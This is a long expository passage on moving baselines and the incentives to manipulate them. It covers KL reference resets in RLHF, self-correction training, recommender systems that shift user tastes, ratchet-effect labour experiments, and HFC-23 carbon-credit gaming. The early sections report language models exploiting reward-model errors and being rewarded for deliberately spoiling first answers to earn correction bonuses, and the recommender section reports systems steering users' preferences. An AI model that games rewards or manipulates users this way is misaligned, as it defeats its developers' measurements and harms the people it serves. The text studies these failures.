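The researchers tuned the penalty weight for the fixed-reference models, but for the smallest Pythia model no weight matched the results with resets. They also compared a run with a weight of 0.3 and a reset every 200 steps to a single-stage run with a weight of 0.06. After about 1,200 steps, when the formula predicts similar outcomes, the two runs earned similar scores from the reward model they were optimizing, but the run with resets earned a clearly higher true reward.

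The formula describes only where training ends up if every stage finishes, and many different models can earn similar scores. Ackermann and colleagues attribute the gap to the kind of solution training settles on. If a reward model scores one answer far above a nearly identical one, and real quality changes gradually between similar answers, at least one of the scores is wrong. A language model that has settled on such a narrow peak is probably exploiting an error, and a small change to its parameters would sharply reduce its reward. On a broad plateau, small changes have little effect on the reward, and the scores are more trustworthy.

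Their measurements on the smallest Pythia model fit this account. Early in each stage, the reward rose quickly and the gradient, which determines the size of each update, was large. After the reward levelled off, the gradient shrank, the model became less sensitive to random changes in its parameters, and the reward model's predictions about its answers became more accurate. The next stage started in that better region, and the new reference made it harder for training to move the model away. Lowering the penalty weight stage by stage while keeping the original reference worked better than a constant weight but not as well as resetting the reference. This suggests that resets help partly because of where the new reference is, as well as by weakening the pull towards the old one.

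The theory behind the explanation assumes that answers vary continuously, but text does not. The advantage also shrank on a second task, following general instructions. Resets beat a fixed reference at only one of three model sizes, 17.4 percent to 16.9 percent, and lost at the largest, 49.2 percent to 52.8 percent. When the researchers repeated the whole procedure three times for the middle size, resets won only in the repetition with the most accurate reward model. Resetting the reference seems to be safest when the reward model has the fewest errors to exploit.

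Ackermann and colleagues prefer to drop the reference and penalize large gradients directly. This method beat the KL penalty at all three sizes on the second task, with 59.2 percent at the largest. It has no baseline that could move, but it would not help against a reward model that is wrong over a broad region.

In all these experiments, the training procedure moves the reference on a fixed schedule. The update credits each answer only for its reward and its departure from the current reference, not for any effect on later references, so the model has no direct incentive to shift them. Earlier work reset the reference whenever the reward stopped rising. This gave the model's performance some influence over when the reference moved, although the update did not reward the model for using that influence.

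### Bonuses for beating one's own first answer

A model has much more control over the baseline when it is rewarded for improving on its own work. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues wanted models to find and fix their own mistakes. A model answers a problem, reads an instruction that there might be an error, and answers again without being told whether its first answer was right.

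Simply rewarding correct second answers did not produce much correction. The models learned to give the best first answer they could and then repeat it, which earns just as much on the training problems as a real second look. Kumar and colleagues therefore added a bonus for progress. If r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, the total over both attempts is

r₁ + r₂ + α(r₂ − r₁) = (1 − α)r₁ + (1 + α)r₂

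where α is the weight of the bonus. When α is above 1, the factor in front of r₁ is negative, so a correct first answer lowers the total. Kumar and colleagues recommend a weight above 1. The last column below uses a weight of 10.

| First answer | Second answer | Total without bonus | Total with α = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | 1 | −9 |
| Right | Right | 2 | 2 |
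| Wrong | Right | 1 | 11 |

A model that can already answer correctly can get a reward of 11 by answering wrong first and then right, compared with 2 for answering right both times.

Adding a reward of α × r₁ for the first answer would remove this incentive. The two terms would then sum to α × r₂, as in potential-based shaping, and the model would do best to be right both times. But this would also remove the extra reward for correcting a wrong answer, which was the purpose of the bonus. A designer who wants to reward correction more than being right from the start has to give the model some incentive to answer wrongly at first.

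Kumar and colleagues relied on the training procedure instead. In the first of two stages, they rewarded only the second answer and used a strong KL penalty to keep the first answer close to what the original model would have written. In the second stage, they rewarded both answers and added the bonus, with a weaker KL penalty on each answer.

According to an appendix, they also trained each attempt only on its own immediate reward. This matters more than the penalty, because the update to the first attempt then includes r₁ but not the later bonus, so spoiling the first answer is not rewarded. When the model writes its second answer, r₁ is already fixed, and subtracting a fixed number does not change the average update. The bonus therefore has the same average effect as multiplying the reward for the second answer by 1 + α. A single network writes both answers, so a change to one can still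 affect the other, but nothing in the updates favours a worse first answer.

The results show little sign that the trained model spoiled its first answers. On a set of 500 competition mathematics problems, the original model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, got 52.6 percent right at first and only 41.4 percent after being told to look again. The trained model got 60.0 percent at first and 64.4 percent on the second try. A version trained without the bonus also started at 60.0 percent but finished at 62.6 percent, so the bonus improved the second answers without measurably reducing the accuracy of the first.

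On programming problems, the accuracy of first answers fell slightly, from 53.7 to 52.4 percent, while that of second answers rose from 56.7 to 64.6 percent. The test has 164 problems, so the drop amounts to two problems and could easily be chance.

Self-correction is usually measured as second-answer accuracy minus first-answer accuracy. Like the bonus, this measure improves when the first answer gets worse. On the mathematics problems it rose by 15.6 points, from −11.2 to 4.4, partly because the original model did so badly when asked to reconsider. Kumar and colleagues also trained a model to answer only once, and it got 61.8 percent right. The model trained to self-correct was 2.6 points more accurate than that on its final answers.

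In *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, Abbasloo and Cheng (2026) describe spoiling first answers as a real exploit they have observed in their own code. They also reran Kumar and colleagues' method on two open models with a bonus weight of 10. They describe rewards as carrying over between the two turns without discounting, which would give the first attempt a share of the later bonus and restore the incentive to spoil that attempt.

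The average accuracy of first answers over nine benchmarks rose from 53.3 to 55.3 percent for Qwen3-8B and from 27.0 to 32.9 percent for Gemma-2 9B. On Gemma, however, four training methods without this bonus all reached about 37 percent. The bonus may have limited the improvement in first answers, but so may the stage that tied them to the original model, which took up half of the training. Results also varied across the three runs by about as much as this shortfall.

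On Gemma, between 4.8 and 5.4 percent of first answers under this method did not follow the required format, compared with less than 2 percent for every other method and for the second answers. A misformatted answer counts as wrong, so writing one is an easy way to set up a correction. The higher rate is also consistent with deliberate spoiling, but does not prove it.

In Abbasloo and Cheng's method, a model answers a question, argues against its answer in a separate context, and then decides whether the objection holds before answering again. The reward includes 1 point for a correct first answer and 1 point for a correct final answer. A correct final answer counts double if both the first answer and the objection were wrong, because the model then has to find the solution itself.

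With these weights, a model that is right throughout earns 1 + 1 = 2 from its answers. One that deliberately gets the first answer wrong earns 0 + 2 = 2 if the objection is also wrong and only 1 if the objection is right, so it can at best break even. In training, first-answer accuracy did not fall relative to the other methods at the same step, and it finished at 55.6 percent on Qwen3-8B and 36.9 percent on Gemma. Abbasloo and Cheng treat this as a check the method had to pass, not as evidence in its favour, because accuracy rose under every method they trained.

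### Recommenders that change what users like

A recommender system chooses which videos, articles or products to show each user, and usually earns its reward from *engagement*, such as clicks or viewing time. It can raise engagement by showing people what they already like or by changing their tastes. An impact penalty on changing tastes would compare users' tastes with some baseline, but nobody can observe the tastes a person would have had without the recommender.

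Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, tried two baselines on simulated users. One was a starting-state baseline, the user's initial preferences. The other was the "natural" shift, or how the preferences would have developed if the system had shown items at random. Showing random items stands in for having no recommender, so this second baseline resembles an inaction baseline.

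The simulated users began with similar tastes. Their choices would be more predictable, and the recommender could earn more engagement, if their tastes shifted to either of two other regions of possible tastes. A recommender trained to maximize long-term engagement drove nearly everyone to a single region. One that maximized only immediate engagement had a similar but weaker effect. Under random recommendations, users' tastes stayed more spread out and drifted in the opposite direction.

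The deviation measure compares how much a user likes the items they chose with how much they would have liked them under the baseline preferences. If someone now rates an article at 0.9 but would have rated it at 0.2 with their original preferences, the article adds 0.7 to the deviation. Carroll and colleagues then trained a recommender on the sum of the engagement scores for the same items under the user's present, initial and natural preferences.

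| Preferences used to score the chosen items | Trained on engagement only | Trained on all three scores |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Natural | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The penalized recommender showed items that users would have liked under either baseline, and their preferences stayed closer to both. Ordinary engagement was about 30 percent lower, which a company would notice. The recommender was optimizing the scores in the last two rows, so the higher scores mainly confirm that training worked and do not establish that the users were better off.

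Each baseline has a weakness also seen in the gridworlds. A recommender judged only by users' initial preferences would try to stop those preferences from changing at all, which is interference. Carroll and colleagues combined the two baselines because they did not trust either alone. They also built the simulation so that manipulating users would be rewarded, so the result does not indicate how strongly real recommenders manipulate users.

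Unlike Krakovna and colleagues, they also tested what happens without a perfect simulator. They trained a model of user behaviour on 7,500 short interaction histories from a mixture of recommenders, and used it to predict how preferences would develop under random recommendations. They then trained new recommenders entirely on these predictions and compared the estimated scores with the true ones.

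The estimated combined score was close to correct for the penalized recommender, at 15.15 compared with a true value of 15.52, but too high for the unpenalized one, at 7.17 compared with 3.36. On the natural baseline alone, the unpenalized recommender had an estimated score of 1.48 and a true score of −1.83. The estimates still ranked the penalized recommender first, but they understated the difference between the two on the natural baseline by more than half. The error was largest for the recommender that moved users furthest, the one a designer would most need to detect.

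In this experiment, the interaction histories were complete before the new recommenders began training, so the recommenders could not influence the estimated baseline. A company that regularly retrains its user model on recent data would lose that protection. Its recommender's past choices would affect the data used for the next estimate of "natural" change, and users' "initial" preferences would already have been shaped by the previous version.

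## Experiments with people whose targets depend on past behaviour

A worker whose output this month sets next month's target can see a reason to slow down without thousands of training episodes. Economists call this the ratchet effect and first studied it in planned economies, where a factory that beat its plan could expect a harder one the next year.

### Why a rising target discourages work

*The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* (Weitzman, 1980) models an enterprise that weighs the reward for doing well now against the tougher targets that will follow. In a two-period example of this tradeoff, an employer pays a bonus of 10 for each unit above a target and deducts 10 for each unit below it. For the worker, the effort of producing y units is equivalent to losing y²/2 in pay. Each extra unit is harder than the last, and at an output of y, the effort of producing one more is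 equivalent to losing about y.

If the target never changes, the worker stops at 10 units, where the effort of making another unit equals the bonus for it. If each unit produced in the first period instead raises the second target by half a unit, an extra unit still earns 10 but reduces the later bonus by 5, so the worker stops at 5 units. The table leaves out the starting target, which affects both rows equally.

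| First-period output | Bonus now | Effort | Bonus lost later | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 5 | 50 | 12.5 | 25 | 12.5 |

In the second period there is no later target to protect, and the worker goes back to producing 10.

With more periods the effect is much stronger. Suppose the target moves a fraction λ of the way towards the latest output each time. An extra unit now raises the next target by λ, the one after by λ(1 − λ), and so on. If b is the bonus per unit and γ the discount factor, the extra unit is worth

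b × (1 − γ)/(1 − γ + γλ)

With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.5, this is about 2 percent of the bonus. Slowing the ratchet to λ = 0.1 raises it only to 9 percent, because each increase in the target is smaller but lasts longer.

When λ is 1, the worker's bonus is b times the change in output since the last period. Summed over periods, these bonuses cancel as in potential-based shaping, but here there is no separate task reward, so most of the worker's reason to make an effort disappears.

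### An employer who cannot promise

In this example the employer follows a fixed formula and could choose a better one. *Planning under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, 1985) studies a harder case, in which the planner learns from a firm's performance and cannot commit to how it will use what it learns.

Suppose an employer cannot tell fast workers from slow ones. A slow worker needs at least 2 in pay per unit to make up for the effort, and a fast worker needs at least 1. The standard job is 10 units a month for a wage of 20, which is just enough to keep a slow worker and leaves a fast one 10 better off. The employer would like fast workers to make 20 units.

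An employer that could commit to its terms would offer a second job that pays slightly more than 30 for 20 units a month. A fast worker would gain slightly more than 10 by accepting, while a slow worker would lose almost 10 and so would stay in the standard job.

Now suppose the employer can change the terms after the first month, with two more months to follow. Anyone who chose the second job must be fast, so the employer can demand 20 units for a wage of 20 from then on, which leaves the worker no gain. A fast worker who takes the standard job gains 10 in each of the three months. To match that, the second job would have to pay 50 in the first month. But at any wage above 40, a slow worker would also take it and quit before the terms changed. No first-month wage attracts only the fast workers, so they keep passing for slow ones.

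Laffont and Tirole (1988), in *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts*, proved that in a two-period model with short-term contracts, no first-period scheme leads agents of every ability to reveal their ability. Agents of different abilities instead produce the same output, which economists call *pooling*.

A promise not to raise targets may not solve the problem either, because managers can get around it. According to *Testing for the Ratchet Effect* (Cardella and Depew, 2016), they can give the job to new workers at a lower rate, move the old workers to other jobs, or reclassify the work.

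### Games between planners and firms

Output restriction is hard to identify in a real workplace because an observer can see what workers produce but not what they could have produced. Laboratory games avoid this problem by assigning each subject an ability.

Cooper, Kagel and colleagues (1999), in *Gaming against managers in incentive systems*, had Chinese students and Chinese managers play a game between firms and planners. The managers had experience of such dealings in their work. According to Cardella and Depew, subjects playing productive firms tended to produce less in the first period than would have earned them the most in that period alone, to avoid a harder target in the second.

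Participants learned to pool only gradually and never did so completely. The pattern was similar for students and managers. Multiplying the payments by five made strategic play significantly more common at the start. Describing the game in terms of planners and managers, instead of in neutral language, made the managers more strategic but had little effect on the students. Experience seems to have helped mainly when the managers could recognize the situation.

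In an earlier experiment by Chaudhuri (1998), which Cardella and Depew also review, most subjects did not hold back at all, and their first-period output revealed whether they were productive. One proposed explanation is that the game was complex and lacked context. Cardella and Depew also suggest that the others had little to fear from producing more, because the subjects who set the quotas rarely raised them after high output. If so, the result reflects how the quotas were set more than whether workers can plan ahead.

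Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2011), in *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, tested whether a labour market would protect productive workers. In their game a worker chose high or low output, and the firm in effect chose a high or low fee to charge the worker for the job. Without competition, many high-ability workers chose low output in the first period to avoid the higher fee in the second. Competition nearly eliminated this behaviour, whether firms competed for workers or workers competed for firms.

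The example of fast and slow workers suggests why. If a rival employer can hire a worker who has turned out to be fast, the first employer cannot push that worker's gain down to nothing. If several workers want one job, a fast worker who poses as slow may lose it to somebody else. In both cases, competition changes the consequences of high output without any promise from the employer.

### Stuffing envelopes

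Subjects in these games chose an output from a list, but Cardella and Depew had people do actual work. At Texas Tech University, 229 participants, mostly students, stuffed and sealed fundraising letters for the alumni association in two ten-minute periods. They worked behind screens, and an experimenter counted the letters in private.

Everyone earned $0.20 per letter in the first period. A comparison group of 42 kept that rate in the second period whatever they did, so they had no strategic reason to work slowly. Their first-period output, which ranged from 17 to 54 letters, was the estimate of what participants could do.

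In the individual condition, anyone who completed more than 29 letters in the first period earned only $0.10 per letter in the second. In the group condition, the rate fell to $0.10 for all seven workers in a session if at least four of them completed more than 29. A third condition used the same group rule but let the seven talk privately for three minutes before they started.

| Condition | Workers | Mean first-period output | Share at 29 or fewer | Share at exactly 28 or 29 |
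|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rate | 42 | 34.6 | 24% | 2% |
| Individual limit | 45 | 29.4 | 71% | 36% |
| Group limit | 42 | 33.5 | 29% | 10% |
| Group limit, with talk | 49 | 31.7 | 53% | 37% |

The individual limit cut average output by 15 percent. About a quarter of workers would have stayed under the limit anyway. If the groups were equally able, roughly six in ten of the rest held back. They did so in their first ten minutes on the job, without the practice that subjects needed in the game with planners. But the instructions stated the exact limit and penalty, so workers did not have to predict how another person would react.

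Holding back in the first period cost a worker of average ability $1.12, the pay for about 5.6 letters. It saved about $4.46 in the second period, because passing the limit would have halved the pay rate on about 45 letters.

Under the group limit, the same sacrifice was usually wasted. One worker's output decided the group's rate only if exactly three of the other six passed 29. If the others all worked at full speed and each had a 76 percent chance of passing, as in the fixed-rate group, this would happen about 12 percent of the time. The average worker would then have given up $1.12 for an expected gain of about $0.53. If everyone else held back, a selfish worker would still have had no reason to join them, because one worker passing the limit would not have affected anyone's rate.

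Restriction returned when workers talked to one another, although talking did not change the payments and nobody could later check who had kept to an agreement. The evidence is weaker here than for the individual limit, because the difference in average output from the fixed-rate group was of borderline statistical significance and workers who had talked to one another are not independent observations. The cluster at 28 and 29 letters is much clearer. Cardella and Depew did not record the conversations, so they cannot say whether the workers made agreements, put pressure on one another or simply understood the rule better.

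Factory workers had used the same method. Cardella and Depew quote a case that Mathewson published in 1931, in which a man fitting brass plates in a woodworking plant found he could easily beat the usual number. His workmates warned him that if the boss noticed, they would all have to match him and the rates would fall.

The group condition also helps to rule out the possibility that workers held back because a limit of 29 suggested that 29 letters was a reasonable amount to do. Workers under the group limit heard the same number and produced almost as much as those on a fixed rate. Workers held back when their own output was likely to affect the later rate.

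### The cost of holding back

Workers in the individual condition were also slower in the second period, when they no longer had a future rate to protect, averaging 39.8 letters compared with 44.6 in the fixed-rate group. Some were earning the lower rate by then, which might have discouraged them. Cardella and Depew tested this with another condition in which all 51 workers moved to $0.10 in the second period regardless of output. These workers averaged 43.6 letters, so the lower rate by itself had little effect.

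Cardella and Depew attribute most of the gap to lost practice. People on a fixed rate improved by 29 percent between the two periods, even though the work looks trivial, and many rearranged their materials or set up small assembly lines. Someone aiming for 29 letters gets less practice and has less reason to look for a faster method. By this estimate, the earlier restriction lowered second-period output by at least 9 percent. A target based on past output can therefore reduce the ability it is supposed to measure.

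The experiment tests only half of the ratchet effect. It shows that people hold back when they know that high output will bring a pay cut, but not whether an employer would impose one, because the experimenters fixed the cut in advance. The limit was also unusually easy to aim at, though Cardella and Depew argue that real workers often have a similar figure in mind because they learn from experience how much they can earn before managers cut the rate.

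Evidence from ordinary workplaces is more limited but supports the same conclusion. In a field experiment by Bellemare and Shearer (2015), which Cardella and Depew summarize, tree planters doing their normal job planted less during a trial period when low enough productivity could earn them a higher pay rate later under the firm's rule.

### Rebates for households

*Residential customer response to real-time pricing* (Wolak, 2006) describes a randomized trial of an electricity rebate with households in Anaheim, California. Households earned money for using less than a reference level on critical days, when power was short. Such a rebate gives households an incentive to consume more to raise their reference level, whereas workers have an incentive to produce less to keep their targets low.

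Randomly assigning households to receive the rebate or join a control group lets researchers measure the real reduction. It is the difference between the two groups' electricity use on the same hot afternoon.

A utility can pay for a larger reduction than the real one even if nobody manipulates anything, so overpayment alone is not evidence of manipulation. Suppose a household's reference level is 10 kWh and, whatever the tariff, it uses 8, 10 or 12 kWh on a critical afternoon with equal probability. It receives a rebate for 2 kWh when it uses 8 and owes nothing when it uses 12. The utility therefore pays for an average reduction of 0.67 kWh per critical day, although the household has changed nothing.

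Evidence of manipulation has to come from the ordinary days that set the reference level. If rebate households use more than the control group on those days, some may be running appliances to raise their future rebates, but others may have moved their laundry from a critical day to the day after, or may be less careful because the rebate makes ordinary use cheaper. With one event still to come, the household with the garage heater in effect pays 0.10 for an ordinary kWh instead of 0.20. A family that leaves the air conditioning on at that price is enjoying the cool air, even though the extra use also raises its reference level.

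Comparing rebate households with a control group cannot separate these explanations, since all of them raise ordinary use. A third group could help if its members received the same rebate but the utility fixed their reference level before the trial. Suppose that on ordinary afternoons the control group uses 10.0 kWh, the group with the preset level uses 10.2, and the group whose own use sets the level uses 10.6. The 0.2 kWh difference between the first two groups would reflect moved laundry and similar changes. The remaining 0.4 kWh would be the effect of letting households influence their own baseline, just as the difference between the individual and group limits isolated the effect of a worker's own output.

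That 0.4 would still combine deliberate waste with ordinary carelessness, but two further comparisons could help tell them apart. First, the experimenter could explain the formula to only some households, because a household that does not know how the utility calculates its level can hardly aim at it. Second, the experimenter could compare when the extra use occurs. Under a formula that averages the three highest days, a household trying to raise its level should concentrate the extra use on its heaviest days, while a careless household would probably use a little more on most days. Neither sign is as clear as a pile of exactly 29 envelopes, because an average has no threshold at which people can stop.

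### Rebates and plain peak prices

A utility can avoid using a baseline by charging more when power is short. *Household Response to Dynamic Pricing of Electricity* (2008) reviews 17 residential pricing experiments. Time-of-use rates, which follow a fixed daily schedule, cut peak use by 3 to 6 percent. Critical-peak pricing, which adds a much higher price on a few days, cut it by 13 to 20 percent for the average customer. Households cannot earn anything under a plain price by using more the week before, because there is no baseline to inflate.

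A trial that compares a rebate with a plain peak price does not isolate the effect of manipulation, because the two schemes also differ in other ways. Suppose electricity normally costs 0.20 per kWh, and compare a rebate of 1.00 with a critical price of 1.20. For a household below its reference level, an extra kWh on a critical day costs 1.20 under either scheme, as a higher bill or as a lost rebate. A household already well above its reference level has no rebate to lose and pays only 0.20. If the rebate group saves less electricity on critical days, this weaker incentive could be the whole reason.

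To isolate the effect of the reference level, the trial also has to charge both groups the same rate on ordinary days and compare their use on the days used to calculate that level. Utilities often combine a high peak price with a discount at other times, so that the average bill stays the same. The discount encourages households on the peak price to use more on ordinary days, which could hide an increase among the rebate households.

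## What plant and market records show about carbon credits and electricity payments

Cardella and Depew could trace slow work to a pay rule because they had control groups and preset limits. Real schemes rarely have these, so anyone who studies plant or market records has to find some other comparison. The word "manipulation" covers three separate claims: that the baseline was wrong, that the participant moved it, and that the participant meant to move it. A participant can move a baseline unintentionally, as the household with the new electric car does.

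### A by-product worth more than the product

Factories that make the refrigerant HCFC-22 also produce HFC-23, a very potent greenhouse gas, as a by-product. The CDM Methodologies Panel's *Note on AM0001 "Incineration of HFC 23 Waste Streams"* gives a range of 1.4 to 4 tonnes for every 100 tonnes of refrigerant. Operators can lower this *waste rate* by adjusting the process, but they have to burn the gas to get rid of it completely.

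The Clean Development Mechanism (CDM), set up under the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, paid plants to burn HFC-23. A project in a developing country earned one credit for each tonne of carbon dioxide, or the equivalent in other gases, that it kept out of the air. A polluter in a richer country could buy the credit and emit one more tonne. The scheme counted a tonne of HFC-23 as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide. *The Net Emissions Impact of HFC-23 Offset Projects* (Munnings, Leard and Bento, 2016) reports that 19 HFC-23 projects had received 540 million credits by July 2015, about a third of all the credits the CDM had issued.

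The baseline was the amount a plant would have released without the project. Officials assumed that it would have vented all its waste gas, so up to certain caps the baseline equalled the waste the plant was currently making. The incinerator destroyed nearly all of this, which gave roughly

credits = 11,700 × tonnes of HFC-23 made and destroyed

A plant could therefore raise its own baseline by making more waste. Destroying the waste gas, HFC-23, cost less than 1 euro per tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent, while credit prices peaked above 24 euros in 2008, according to Carbon Pulse's *HFC-23 CDM projects may not be that bad after all, study suggests* (2016). At a waste rate of 2 percent, a plant making 10,000 tonnes of refrigerant a year would destroy 200 tonnes of HFC-23 and earn 2.34 million credits. At 3 percent, it would earn 3.51 million. At the peak price, the extra 100 tonnes of HFC-23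 would earn the plant about 27 million euros after the cost of destroying it.

Even at 10 euros a credit and a waste rate of 3 percent, the waste from making one tonne of refrigerant would earn about 3,500 euros. The refrigerant itself was worth much less. CDM Watch's *Revision to AM0001 to address methodological issues* (2010), a campaign group's request for tighter rules, cites a trade magazine's report that the Chinese price fell in 2008 to 8,000 yuan a tonne, about 800 euros at the time.

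The extra waste did little harm at the plant because the incinerator destroyed it. The harm came when a buyer emitted another tonne using a credit that represented no real reduction.

### Caps that became targets

The CDM's officials had foreseen the problem and set two caps. A plant could earn credits only on refrigerant output up to its highest annual output between 2000 and 2004, and only on waste up to a rate of 3 percent or its lowest annual rate in that period, whichever was lower.

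The caps removed the reward for waste above them, but each tonne below them was worth as much as before. A plant with a 3 percent cap that cut its waste rate to 2 percent would lose a third of its credits, so the most profitable waste rate was the cap.

CDM Watch compared the caps with the plants' own monitoring reports. Of the 17 projects that had received credits, 11 ran at or just above their capped waste rate, although most plants' rates had varied much more before the scheme. The rates at three others moved above and below the cap, perhaps because their managers did not know about the incentive or did not want to act on it.

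This clustering does not prove that plants made extra waste. HFC-23 uses up fluorine that the plant has paid for, so managers have an ordinary reason to reduce it. A manager who reduces the waste rate but stops when the credits begin to fall also ends up at the cap. The baseline is still too high in this case, but because the plant passed up an improvement, not because it made extra waste.

Two plants provide a better test because each reached its cap on refrigerant output before the end of a crediting year and kept producing, so its waste gas earned nothing for several months. Both ran at much lower waste rates in those months. One of them was at Changshu in China. Before the scheme, its lowest annual waste rate was 1.64 percent, and while it could earn credits, its rate stayed above the separate cap on waste rates. From December 2008 to April 2009, when it could not earn credits, its rate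 averaged 1.1 percent. The waste rate also depends on a plant's catalyst and on how hard the plant is running. The CDM Methodologies Panel, which advised the CDM's governing board, noted that Changshu's refrigerant output was in its usual range during those months.

Here the counterfactual is the same plant a few months earlier or later. If 1.1 percent was its natural waste rate, about a third of the waste gas that earned it credits would not have existed without them, and the plant's own operation made the baseline wrong. A waste rate that falls when credits stop and rises when they resume also suggests intent, though nobody has produced an instruction from a manager. The evidence is narrow because only two of about 160 monitoring reports covered a period without credits. Carbon Market Watch (2011) nevertheless describes the plants as intentionally run to maximize credits, which the records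 cannot establish for the other plants.

Refrigerant output followed the other cap. One plant made 15 to 20 tonnes a day until it reached the creditable amount, then cut back or shut down, and restarted on the first day of the next crediting year. The panel counted twelve plants that stopped production at the cap. Demand is unlikely to have run out at exactly that point in so many places, so some plants were probably making refrigerant partly to produce its waste.

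Lambert Schneider's 2011 evaluation of HFC-23 projects also found that the safeguards had failed. *Perverse incentives under the CDM* (Calel, 2011) calls this evidence compelling but argues that a better estimate of the baseline would not solve the problem. In Calel's model, a developer decides whether to start production, and the board then decides whether to issue credits. Suppose a plant would emit 100 tonnes without an incinerator and 1 tonne with one, and the developer would otherwise invest in something that emits nothing. The board would prefer that the plant not exist, but once it is running, refusing credits means 100 tonnes of emissions and granting them means 1 tonne, so the board grants them. The developer foresees this and builds the plant, even if the board knows the true baseline.

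The model leaves out the buyers, who can use the 99 credits to emit 99 tonnes, so total emissions are 100 tonnes whether or not the board gives in. A board that counted those emissions would gain nothing by issuing the credits and could credibly refuse. According to EIA (2010), a campaign group, the World Bank had invested in HFC-23 credits and publicly defended the crediting method. The real board still suspended the method in 2010, and a later version capped the waste rate at 1 percent, just below the lowest rate seen at Changshu.

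### What happened in Russia without the caps

Russian plants earned credits under Joint Implementation, a parallel Kyoto scheme for industrialized countries. Host governments could approve projects and issue credits without international oversight, and 97 percent of the scheme's credits were issued this way. Yeo (2015), in *Russian industry paid to increase emissions under UN carbon credits scheme*, reports that three of the four Russian waste-gas projects lost their safeguards against producing extra waste and that the fourth never had any.

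Schneider and Anja Kollmuss examined the plants' data in 2015. Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases* reports their finding that waste generation rose to "unprecedented levels" once it could earn credits, with no matching rise in useful products. The clearest figures come from a plant in Perm that makes sulphur hexafluoride (SF6), a gas used in electrical equipment, and loses some of it as waste. The plant produced 2 tonnes of waste SF6 for every 100 tonnes of product before it could earn credits, and 16.9 tonnes for every 100 between 2008 and 2010.

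Schneider estimated that the Russian plants received between 28 and 33 million credits too many. Yeo reports that they received 54 million in total, so more than half of the credits represented no real reduction.

The counterfactual is each plant's own earlier waste rate. An eightfold increase is too large to dismiss as ordinary variation, and the waste came from the plant's own process, so there is strong evidence that the baseline was wrong and that the plant moved it. Intent is inferred from the size and timing of the change. The companies did not respond to requests for comment from *Nature*, which first published the article.

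The comparison with the CDM suggests that the caps limited the damage, even though they did not remove the incentive. Plants in China and Mexico had rates close to a cap of 3 percent or less, while the Perm plant far exceeded its old rate. The comparison is loose because SF6 and HFC-23 come from different processes, and because the Russian plants had weak oversight as well as no caps when they began earning credits.

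A baseline can also be badly wrong when nobody has changed what a plant does. *Has JI Reduced GHG Emissions?* (2015), a working paper from the Stockholm Environment Institute, examined Ukrainian projects that earned credits for removing coal from waste heaps before it could catch fire. The developers cited surveys in which 78 or 83 percent of the heaps in a region had burned at some time, then assumed that the same percentage of the *coal* in their own heaps would have burned completely within the five-year crediting period. The working paper compared the projects' claims with national statistics and found that they were in effect claiming to produce about 30 percent of Ukraine's coal. The developers inflated the baseline on paper, but the coal statistics don't show whether they knew they were misreading the surveys.

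### Whether the errors cancelled out

A plant can also receive too few credits. If its refrigerant output would have grown anyway, the caps leave some of the waste gas it incinerates without credit. Munnings and colleagues examined whether these uncredited reductions made up for unearned credits at 12 CDM plants, 11 in China and one in Mexico, from 2006 to 2013.

Nobody observed what these plants would have emitted without the scheme, so the study compares the credits with three projections. The figures below are in tonnes of HFC-23 and use the baselines the plants received.

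| Projected emissions without credits | Credited but not reduced | Reduced but not credited | Net effect on emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low: plants gradually install incinerators anyway | 11,484 | 3,507 | +7,977 |
| Intermediate: growth of 4.6% a year until 2008, then none | 5,926 | 5,941 | −15 |
| High: continued growth and no incinerators | 187 | 34,187 | −34,000 |

Munnings and colleagues think the two errors probably roughly cancelled, as they do almost exactly in the middle row. That row is based on one industry expert's view of how fast a single plant might grow. The low projection assumes that plants would have installed incinerators without being paid, but the study found no plant in a developing country that had done so. The high projection uses the growth rate of all refrigerant plants in developing countries, including new ones, which the CDM excluded. Applying that rate to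 the existing plants implies that their emissions would have nearly tripled between 2002 and 2013.

The monitoring reports are also evidence against the idea that most plants would have exceeded their caps without credits. A plant that would have done so should have kept producing after reaching its cap. Six plants did, but twelve stopped. The study tests an extreme version of this objection by assuming that two plants that cut output sharply at the cap would have emitted nothing without the scheme. Under that assumption, the middle row changes from a near-zero effect to an increase of 2,736 tonnes, or about 40 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent.

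Even if the errors did cancel out, some plants could still have moved their baselines before crediting began. The CDM announced the programme in 2003 but set the caps using records up to the end of 2004, so plants had more than a year to raise their caps. Munnings and colleagues estimated this effect by making three projections of what each plant's record would have been without this opportunity. On average, the actual records led to 3,400 more tonnes of unearned credit than the projected ones, or about 40 million credits. This figure combines deliberate inflation with any real growth that the projections missed.

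### How a power market estimates normal use

In electricity markets, a customer's *baseline load* is an estimate of its normal use. Chen and Kleit (2016), in *Money for Nothing?*, describe the rule at PJM, which runs the power grid in much of the eastern United States. To estimate a customer's normal use in a given weekday hour, PJM took that hour's use on the five most recent weekdays when the customer had not sold a reduction, and averaged the four highest figures. It excluded days more than 45 days old.

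For the many customers without hourly meters, PJM used to apply fixed savings estimates based on old data, but later replaced these with samples of current meter readings. According to an order from the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC, 2026), PJM made the change because sampling was more accurate. The fixed estimates could be wrong even if no customer had influenced them.

Ellman and Xiao (2021), in *Incentives to Manipulate Demand Response Baselines With Uncertain Event Schedules*, extend the arithmetic of the garage heater to event days that the customer cannot predict. If the baseline is the mean of the last N ordinary days and the rebate is r per unit, one extra unit is worth

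M × r / N

where M is the expected number of future event days whose baseline will include that ordinary day. This assumes that customers also pay a penalty at the same rate when they exceed their baseline.

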